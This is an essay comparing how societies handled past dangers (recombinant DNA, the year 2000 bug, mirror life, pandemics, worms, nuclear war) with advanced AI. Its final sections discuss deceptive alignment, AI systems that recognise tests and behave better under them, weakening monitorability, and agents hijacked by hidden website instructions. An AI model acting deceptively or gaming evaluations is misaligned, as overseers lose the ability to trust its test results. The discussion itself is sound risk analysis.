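The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. This left a serious gap, because at about the same time the Soviet Union was secretly starting a weapons programme that used genetic engineering, partly to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Soviet biologists attended the conference, but laboratory safety rules could not stop a government that wanted to make dangerous organisms.

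The public also had little say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that biologists kept control of the decision by defining the problem as containment, on which they were the experts. One of only four non-scientists who took part recalls, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their job was to warn the others how severely society would punish them if something escaped.

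Wider participation would probably not have stopped the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review them. After several months the panel recommended allowing the work under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

The focus on containment later caused a different problem. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that people who had come to equate safety with keeping organisms indoors had little guidance for genetically modified crops, which farmers plant outdoors.

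### Two digits for the year

Computer memory was once so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. A program could work out in 1999 that someone born in 1965 was 34, because 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 the same program would calculate 0 − 65 and get −65. It might then reject the answer, stop working, or carry on and miscalculate a pension. A few problems came early. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued a supplier because the shop's tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

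Each repair was simple, but programmers had to find every date in millions of lines of old, often undocumented code. They could expand the year to four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing, which kept two digits and interpreted, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the fault, and some programs failed in January 2020, apparently because their window ended at 2019.

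*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts spending on the year 2000 bug by American government and businesses at about $100 billion, and gives worldwide estimates of $320 billion to $500 billion. The true cost was somewhat lower, because some of the money bought new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

Few failures followed, and the date change caused no major disruption anywhere. The committee's examples include delayed payments in the Medicare insurance programme, an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange and a temporary loss of performance in an American spy satellite system. In England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

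### Whether the repairs were necessary

Italy, Spain and Russia spent much less per person on the year 2000 bug than the United States and had little more trouble. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited for their systems to fail and then repaired them. Some predictions were also badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, which control equipment such as lifts and pumps, to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

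The Senate committee judged the spending necessary and offered several explanations for the good results abroad. Other countries depended less on computers. They did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using tools and experience that Americans had already paid for. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites. Some organisations set their clocks back or switched to manual operation. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that people in developing countries were more used to coping when things went wrong.

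Failures abroad may also have been more common than they looked, though any that people could keep quiet about cannot have been disasters. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to mention their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. On the official international website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there.

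Another congressman, Stephen Horn, argued that company boards would never have approved hundreds of millions of dollars for unnecessary repairs (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). The boards' approval is weak evidence that the repairs were needed, because they were listening to the same consultants as the government. Directors also had more to fear from a lawsuit over a failure than from overspending.

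Both sides are probably right about different parts of the spending. The results abroad suggest that the last $50 billion of American spending achieved little, but they do not show that the first $50 billion was also ineffective. Unrepaired programs failed when banks and insurers set their clocks forward in tests, and errors could have spread between banks faster than staff could correct them. A small shop or an office with few computers could reasonably have waited for something to fail before fixing it.

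### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention looks like wasted effort because people see what they spent but not the harm they avoided. This is called the preparedness paradox. A quiet January in 2000 was likely if the year 2000 bug had been dangerous and the repairs had worked, and also likely if the bug had never been dangerous, so it should have changed hardly anyone's mind about the danger. For example, if the chances of a quiet month were 90% in the first case and 95% in the second, someone who had started out undecided should have lowered the probability that the bug had been dangerous from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%.

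People often take a quiet outcome as proof that the worriers were wrong. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* noted in 2009 that no official body had studied the spending since the Senate's report, and suggested that everyone was a little embarrassed. This weakens politicians' incentive to prevent harm. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

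People who make bad predictions can also use the paradox as an excuse. After January 2000 passed quietly, a consultant who had sold useless repairs could credit them just as easily as one who had sold vital repairs. Telling the two apart requires finding out what would have happened without the effort. Scientists used a simulation to do this for the ozone layer. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules step by step and nothing went wrong, which is good evidence that the strictest precautions were unnecessary, at least by the time it relaxed them.

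### A warning about organisms that do not exist

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Evolution cannot produce mirror life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might one day create mirror bacteria in a laboratory.

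Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, much as a right-hand glove fits only a right hand. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that mirror bacteria might therefore escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them either. The 38 scientists could not rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and caused widespread deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

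They gave several reasons why a reaction would come too late. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, or someone else might make a version without the safeguard. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest, field and ocean. Shortening the response lag, *L*, would not help much, because no response would take full effect.

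Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), written for RAND, an American research institute. They also thought that adjusting the rules gradually as danger signs appear would give little protection, because there would be few reliable signs before the first mirror organism existed.

The evidence on mirror life is theoretical, and nobody can safely test it by making the organism. Immune systems often fail to produce antibodies against mirror proteins, but that does not prove they would miss a whole mirror bacterium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some of the sugars that help immune systems recognise cells already vary in handedness between species. It also cites Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, who says scientists could check much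 of this with experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making mirror life.

Wildavsky's objection to giving up large benefits because of an improbable disaster hardly applies to mirror life. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits of mirror life itself beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. If a ban would give up so little, even a small chance that Adamala and colleagues are right is enough to justify it.

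### What scientists and governments have done since 2024

Biologists raised the danger in *Science* as early as 1992, but nobody followed up with a thorough study. In 2019, according to Ireland, the US National Science Foundation still gave $4 million to a group that wanted to design and "safely deploy" mirror cells. A detailed study came only in 2024, when specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, including people who had worked towards creating mirror cells, published a long technical report with their warning.

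Several American funders have since refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying. Nearly a hundred experts and officials met in Paris in June 2025, and the scientists and ethicists there concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, according to the Institut Pasteur. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* quotes the conclusion of the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". The working group, whose chairs come from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, is preparing recommendations for governments.

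An American and a Chinese arms control organisation have jointly declared that mirror organisms should never exist, and the British government has promised to work on the risk, according to the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect them. None of these steps is a binding international ban.

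Scientists disagree most about related research. Some tools for making mirror molecules efficiently could also help someone make a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built the most useful of them, while others think restricting them would hold back medicine. At a 2026 meeting, Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA argued for a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of sweeping rules (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)).

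### Why people could act early

In all three cases people could explain how the harm would happen, so they knew what to stop or repair. The cases differed in who had to act, how much it cost and how long the effort had to last.

| | Recombinant DNA | Year 2000 bug | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cause of harm | Bacteria with tumour-virus DNA, toxins or drug resistance escape | Programs misread the year 2000 | Immune systems and predators fail to stop reversed bacteria |
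| Who had to act | A small field that relied on public grants | Millions of organisations | A few laboratories and their funders |
| Cost | Seven months' pause on some experiments, then strict rules for several years | $320 billion to $500 billion worldwide | Few known benefits |
| How long the effort has to last | Until scientists understood the risk | Until 1 January 2000 | Indefinitely |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that resembled AI development, Asilomar among them. Restraint seemed more likely when the field was small, the risk was easy to see, respected scientists and journals supported it, and governments looked ready to step in. Asilomar had all these advantages, and NIH could also withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules. Berg wrote in 2008 that such a meeting would be much harder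 to repeat, because so many biologists had since gone to work for companies.

The response to the year 2000 bug shows that acting before any harm does not always require a small group. Most organisations that repaired their computers were mainly protecting themselves, so they had a reason to pay even if others did nothing. They also had a deadline that nobody could dispute. By contrast, a biologist who gives up a dangerous experiment mostly protects other people, and gains nothing if a rival does it anyway.

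Few laboratories are involved in mirror life so far, and Collingridge's dilemma is weaker than usual because people have foreseen the need for control while control is still easy. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a military advantage and already existed when scientists raised the alarm. But a ban on mirror life would have to hold after the work became possible and as it became cheaper. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may try to create it anyway, because they reject the warning, trust their own safeguards or think they could control mirror life as a weapon.

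## What the cases have in common and where they differ

These dangers, which range from HIV to mirror life, differ in nearly everything that affects how well people can respond. The lags in this table are rough and are measured from the first harm. For HIV, that date is estimated at about 1920, and for SARS and COVID-19 it is the date of the first known cases.

| Case | Warning before harm | Speed of growth | Response lag | Earlier preparation | Lost for good |
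|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | None | Doubled every 7 years, then every 2.5 | About 76 years to effective treatment | Cancer research on retroviruses | About 44 million lives |
| SARS | None | Each case infected 2 to 4 others | About 8 months to containment | Hospitals and contact tracing | Nearly 800 lives |
| COVID-19 | SARS and MERS | Doubled every 2 to 3 days | About 3 months to US distancing, 12 to vaccines | Research on mRNA and MERS | About 18 million lives outside China by December 2021 |
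| Slammer worm | Earlier worms and a 2002 paper | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Under an hour to block its traffic | A patch that many owners had not installed | Very little |
| AI-found software flaws | Anthropic's tests of its own model | Comparable open-weight model after 7 months | Unclear; 12% of reported open-source flaws patched after 7 months | Early access for selected organisations | Not yet known |
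| CFCs | Theory published in 1974 | Built up over decades | About 20 years to a ban in richer countries | Ozone records since the 1950s | Probably some deaths from skin cancer |
| Nuclear war | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and near misses | Missiles arrive within about 30 minutes | Minutes to decide, no time to adapt | Backup sensors, coded locks, a hotline | Nothing since 1945; perhaps billions of lives in a full war |
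| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own reasoning | No known harm | None, because the pause came first | A small field that relied on public grants | Some months of research |
| Year 2000 bug | A fixed date | All at once | None where repairs came first | Repairs costing $320 billion to $500 billion | Very little |
| Mirror life | Theory | Unknown, but it could spread by itself | No response would take full effect | Funders' refusal to pay for it | Nothing so far |

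Speed alone does not explain the losses. HIV was the slowest of the epidemics and killed the most people, while Slammer, which carried no destructive instructions, grew fastest and did almost no lasting damage. HIV spread unnoticed for so long that its slowness gave little protection. At the rates in the table, infections doubled about 14 times between 1920 and 1981, a more than 10,000-fold increase.

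### How late a response can come

During a response lag *L*, a harm of size *H* that doubles every *T* grows to:

*H* × 2^(*L*/*T*)

Adaptation works only if this stays below *S*, the most harm that the society can survive and recover from. Solving for *L* gives the longest lag the society can afford:

*L* < *T* × log₂(*S*/*H*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between *H* and *S*. If 1,000 people have a disease and the hospitals can cope with 100,000, about 6.6 doublings remain. If infections double every three days, a response has to take effect within 20 days. Doubling the hospitals' capacity would add only three days, and so would noticing the outbreak at 500 infections instead of 1,000. Slowing the spread so that infections double every six days would add 20 days.

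| Threat | Doubling time | Time to grow from 1 infection to 10,000 | Growth during a 14-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV after 1960 | 2.5 years | 33 years | About 1% |
| COVID-19 | 3 days | 40 days | About 25-fold |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 8 hours | Saturation |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes | Saturation |

Saturation means the worm has infected nearly every machine it can. At Slammer's initial pace, ten minutes is about 70 doublings, enough to turn one infection into more than a billion trillion. The internet had at least 75,000 vulnerable machines, so the worm ran out of machines to infect long before reaching that number.

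For COVID-19, part of the lag came after governments had acted. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues found that distancing usually took at least nine days to show up in the figures (*Challenges in control of COVID-19*, 2021). After Britain told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold. An official who wanted to keep daily cases below a certain number therefore had to act when they were at about an eighth of that number. Early studies from China had suggested that cases doubled every six or seven days, in which case they would have grown less than threefold in those nine days.

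Pellis and colleagues thought public discussion paid too much attention to the reproduction number, *R*₀, which contains no information about time. With an *R*₀ of 2.2, cases could double every 7.4 days or every 3.5 days, depending on how soon infected people pass on the virus. Over a 14-day lag, cases would grow about fourfold at the slower rate and sixteenfold at the faster one.

### Reacting without a forecast

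A quick response can make up for poor predictions. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) simulated a government that tightened restrictions when hospital cases rose above a target and loosened them when cases fell below it. The government did not know how contagious the virus was. Across 400 runs, *R*₀ varied between 1.04 and 5.18, and the average time from infection to hospital varied between 4 and 28 days. After the first two months, infections stayed below 550 in every run. Under a schedule fixed in advance, infections passed 13,500 in 40% of runs.

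This supports Wildavsky's view that people can manage dangers they cannot forecast, but how well they do so depends on the delay before they respond. When the simulated government reacted to test results two days old instead of hospital figures 14 days old, an outbreak caused 80% fewer cases, and restrictions were slightly lighter on average. When it revised restrictions only every four weeks, cases swung up and down. Better rules for adjusting restrictions could not remove the limit that the delay imposed.

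van Heusden and colleagues also assumed that the strictest measures could stop the virus and that the government would always use them when the rule required it. The second assumption is optimistic for any real government. The first would fail for mirror bacteria that had already spread through soil and oceans.

### Where the doubling model fails

Growth slows as victims run out, so a doubling time measured early exaggerates what comes later. Moore and colleagues modelled worms with an equation that allows for this, in which *i* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and *β* is the rate at which each infected machine finds others:

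rate of change of *i* = *β* × *i* × (1 − *i*)

While *i* is small, the last term is close to 1 and the worm grows exponentially. When half the machines are infected, each copy finds new victims at half its original rate. Slammer slowed sooner than this equation predicts, because after about three minutes its own traffic was clogging the networks.

Epidemics can also slow while most people are still uninfected. *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* found that in many districts in 2014, Ebola cases did not grow exponentially. It also cites evidence that total AIDS cases in the United States grew roughly with the cube of time during the 1980s, although most modellers had expected exponential growth. Under cubic growth, the doubling time is about a quarter of the epidemic's age, so it rises from about six months at year two to about two years at year eight. Diseases that spread through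 close contact tend to move through small groups, where an infected person soon runs out of new people to infect. People also become more careful when those around them fall ill.

These effects mostly make the model too pessimistic, though it can be too optimistic when a response is quick but incomplete. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, the hundred largest internet providers blocked a worm on 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Even when the providers reacted in under a second, a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red infected at least 18% of the machines within a day, because it spread along the paths they did not cover.

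The time defenders had also depended on the type of response. They would have had to react within 20 minutes to contain Code Red by blocking the addresses of infected machines, because each new victim had a new address. They would have had two hours if they could recognise the worm's code and block traffic containing it.

The model does not describe the other cases in the table well. CFCs accumulated gradually and keep doing damage after a ban takes effect. The year 2000 bug threatened many systems on the same day, and a nuclear war could do most of its direct damage within hours. For these dangers, it matters more whether people act before the harm starts and whether they can undo the harm.

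### MIRI's six features

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to investigate which historical cases could help predict how governments would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. They wanted to know whether political leaders and other elites would cope without special efforts by people worried about AI. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* gave some reasons for doubt, including the Iraq War and the possibility that AI would arrive suddenly.

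MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of AGI that would make a past case informative if the case shared them:

1. It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience with it when that happens.
3. A good outcome may require difficult coordination between countries.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
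5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people worldwide.

The 2008 financial crisis seemed the most useful of the cases Sinick looked at in any detail. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who nevertheless failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick blamed overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters, citing officials who ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some risks also fell outside every agency's responsibilities. He called the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal with AI successfully.

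Smallpox was a poorer match because, by the time countries set out to eradicate it, people had known the disease for thousands of years and several countries had already eliminated it at home.

Sinick also thought climate change was a weak guide, because its worst effects would fall on poor people in poor countries, which gives policymakers less personal reason to act. He expected it to do far less damage than AGI might, but that comparison depends on how dangerous AGI is. Leaving out climate change removes a prominent case of slow and inadequate action from the record.

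MIRI published these findings early to get feedback and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick's account of the financial crisis relied on one book, and his notes on CFCs summarised the first hundred pages of another. He thought the Cuban missile crisis counted against trusting elites even if the chance of nuclear war had been only 1%, since leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid one. MIRI warned that this was only a guess.

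The ratings below apply the same six features to the cases in the first table. They are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could change several of them.

| Case | Uncertain timing | Little experience | Global coordination | Work in advance | Leaders' personal stake | Worldwide stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| SARS and COVID-19 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
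| Worms | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI-found software flaws | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Year 2000 bug | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Mirror life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

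Pandemics, nuclear war and mirror life match AGI most closely. Computer worms and the year 2000 bug, which did little lasting damage, match it poorly. People therefore have the least experience of safe trial and error with the dangers most like AGI. CFCs are the main encouraging exception, since they match AGI fairly well and governments dealt with them successfully.

Counting matches does not measure how hard a problem is, because leaders' personal stake makes success more likely, while most of the other features make it less likely. The list also leaves out how fast the harm grows and whether people can reverse it, perhaps because MIRI designed it to study policymakers' competence. On those two points, Slammer and mirror life are more worrying than most of the other cases.

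### Which cases people remember

Studies like Sinick's start from events people remember, which are the dramatic and well-documented ones. Few people outside virology have heard of group O, for example, a relative of pandemic HIV that stayed mostly in and around Cameroon. A disaster with no survivors would leave no record, and the resulting bias is called the anthropic shadow.

In an exchange under *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a reader told Sinick that the ratio of successes to failures in such a set of cases was "almost meaningless". Sinick thought this too strong and replied that the project was also looking for systematic differences between the successes and the failures. That comparison is more useful than a success rate, but a biased choice of cases can distort it too. If historians mostly record slow responses that ended badly, for example, delay will look more dangerous than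 it is.

Other readers disputed which cases belonged in the set. One reader of *How well will policymakers handle AGI?* argued that the invention of nuclear weapons was by far the best comparison, because it began with a new scientific insight, could proceed in secret and gave the first country to succeed a large advantage. Another asked why Sinick had left out the world wars, since John Maynard Keynes and others had predicted the second one long before it began. A reader of *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, a companion study, suggested choosing a subject and then examining every long-term prediction about it, for example by taking the first hundred studies in a database search. The same method would work for threats. Someone could record what happened with every new human virus identified since 1970.

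The claim that "we coped" also comes from survivors and leaves out everyone who died, including the many people with AIDS who could not get a treatment that already existed. In the model above, *S* is what a society can survive, and a society can survive millions of deaths. Anyone who cites HIV as evidence that reacting is good enough is accepting losses of that size.

Most of the successful reactions in the table also relied on work done before the harm appeared, so the record is weaker evidence that reaction alone is enough. Hindsight exaggerates this point a little. Research on retroviruses looks like preparation for HIV only because HIV turned out to be a retrovirus. Historians can find earlier work that helped with almost any successful response, but nobody lists the research that would have helped against diseases that never appeared. A fair estimate of what preparation achieves would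 have to include the cost of that unused work.

### Disasters that never came

The record is biased towards pessimism in other ways. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* describes forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic that were far too high. One, using data up to the end of August, predicted 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000.

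That forecast was partly a warning of what would happen if nobody did more. But the extra effort that followed cannot explain all of the gap. Another model's best case, which assumed much greater efforts, projected 40,000 cases in a single Liberian county, while all of Liberia reported fewer than 11,000. Immunity cannot explain the gap either, since the vast majority of people were still susceptible when the epidemic ended.

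Some of the difference probably came from families who changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Historians can easily miss this kind of adaptation because it has no budget, treaty or starting date. Forecasters also find it hard to include, because they can extend a trend with a simple formula but would have to guess how millions of frightened people will behave.

Older predictions of disaster have a mixed record too. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) examined the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Almost fifty years after Wiener's death, little of this had happened, though the study did not rule it out. Sinick thought that Wiener had relied too much on one big idea and had not revised it as evidence came in.

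The main claim of *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 book about population and resources, was conditional: if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100. Sinick first took the book for another failed prophecy, but changed his mind after reading it and concluded that many of its critics and defenders had seriously misrepresented it. A warning that is widely considered a false alarm may therefore not be one.

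More than a century ago, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out how carbon dioxide warms the planet, with an equation that scientists still use. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels. He also expected warming to do more good than harm, so anyone who had acted on his forecast might have burned more coal.

Nobody knows what share of serious warnings came true. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* tried to measure the accuracy of past forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found that they were often too vague to be judged right or wrong.

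## Whether the record carries over to advanced AI

No past case matches advanced AI exactly, so anyone who argues from the record has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to support a forecast. People who group AI with electricity and the internet expect societies to adapt to it over decades. Those who group it with nuclear war or mirror life fear that a society that waits for serious harm before acting may be unable to recover. Both sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which features of AI matter for the comparison.

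### How quickly people adopt AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI is a technology like electricity. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool and that it will change society only as fast as people and institutions change, not that it is unimportant. Researchers may invent a new method overnight, but companies have to build products with it, and users have to change how they work. Since benefits and harms come mainly from use, a sudden advance in a laboratory would still affect society gradually.

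Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous uses of AI to spread slowly too. They previously reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, for predicting sepsis, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked accurate in tests partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

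The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to overtake people within years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot in seconds. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

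Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures exaggerate adoption because they don't measure how much people use the tools. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a bad policy from a chatbot in one sitting. All these numbers date from 2025 or earlier, and use has grown since.

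The average speed of adoption matters a lot for jobs and productivity but much less for the worst harms, because slow adoption gives an institution time to adapt to its own use of AI but not to other people's. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and start using them immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Criminals can also use AI before slower adopters such as hospitals do, as the AI-run attacks of autumn 2026 showed.

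### Whether dangerous systems would fail early tests

A misaligned AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a very capable AI to make paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given such a system the power to do this, because organisations hand over important work only after a system has done well at less important work. If a robot stole from a shop because its owner had asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible", the owner would stop using it long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

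Some companies are less careful than this. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The AI Futures Project notes that X took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The episode counts against the idea that companies always test first. But people noticed the failure and X could correct it, so the episode also fits Wildavsky's account of trial and error.

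Even if a system behaves the same way in tests and in real use, passing the tests doesn't prove it is safe. By the rule of three, a system that does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent tests could still do harm in up to 0.3% of real uses, at 95% confidence. If people use it a million times a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. With most products, users would soon report the failures and the company would fix them. The calculation assumes, however, that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If a system can recognise a test and behaves better because of it, no number of clean results sets an upper limit on how often it will do harm in real use.

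In the extreme case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to act on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to look for deception, and protecting the computers and institutions that a misaligned system would have to attack. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

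### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already more or less fixed, and better measurements soon ruled out a collision. The chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends largely on decisions that nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because they are based on neither similar past events nor a precise model.

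The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction holds up. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Some facts known only to a few governments, such as whether China's leaders plan to invade Taiwan soon, might also settle much of that question.

The AI Futures Project's other objection comes from COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen divided people thinking about the virus into "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers extended the curve of cases and expected a disaster. Base-raters replied that very bad outcomes are rare and that the curve might not continue outside China. Cowen leaned only slightly towards the growthers, who turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project concedes that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing,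 such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The Ebola forecasts for Liberia in 2014 are another example. Extrapolation is therefore not especially reliable, and the case for acting on it depends on how much worse it would be to ignore a true warning than to heed a false one.

The asteroid comparison also leaves out how much time is available. Astronomers had seven years before YR4 could arrive, and they knew a few months of observation would probably show whether it would hit Earth. AI research could help in the same way only if it established whether the risk was real before somebody built a dangerous system. People can judge a risk speculative on present evidence without knowing how long they have to collect more.

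### How people adjust

Forecasts of harm often assume that society will carry on as before when a new danger arrives. The blog post *Always Account for Adaptation* describes how its author was convinced in early March 2020 that slow-moving Western countries would let COVID-19 overwhelm their hospitals. Most of them responded, many aggressively, and hospitals mostly coped. The author expects people to adapt to AI too, for example by restricting AI agents to trusted sites if hidden instructions on websites can hijack them, and by no longer believing videos from strangers if anyone can fake one.

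The post similarly argues that most organisations have poor computer security, yet few suffer serious harm. This suggests that they spend little on security because attacks are rarely worth worrying about, so they could improve it a lot, fairly cheaply, if attacks got worse.

People do adjust, and earlier forecasters underestimated how much. But most owners of machines infected by Code Red waited to install the patch, even though it was free and they had a date for the next attack. Adjusting late can also lead to many deaths, judging by the Columbia model of American distancing. The blog post accepts that adaptation will be clumsy and costly, and it makes an exception for AI capabilities that are secret, sudden and concentrated in few hands.

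That exception closely resembles the AI Futures Project's main scenario, in which a company secretly uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Concentration is already common, since Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview about seven months before a comparable open-weight model existed. But Anthropic announced that model, so outsiders could at least start preparing. An optimist about adaptation therefore has good reason to worry about secrecy, even without believing any particular forecast of disaster.

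### Learning from an error that nobody survives

The basic objection to relying on the record, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2002 and repeated in 2013, is that trial and error cannot work for existential risks. He defines these as risks that threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Trial and error requires someone to survive the error and correct it, so people would have to foresee an existential danger and pay to prevent it before it ever happened. Bostrom added that the institutions and habits people developed for smaller dangers may be poor guides, because they all grew out of disasters that left survivors.

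Hardly anyone disputes that people can't learn by trial and error from a catastrophe they can't recover from, and Wildavsky, who favored trial and error, made an exception for such cases. But this argument doesn't show that AI poses an existential risk, and it doesn't rule out learning from smaller errors. There has never been a full nuclear war, yet NORAD learned from false alarms caused by a faulty chip, and both superpowers learned from the Cuban missile crisis. Whether people can learn about advanced AI in this way depends on how closely the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones.

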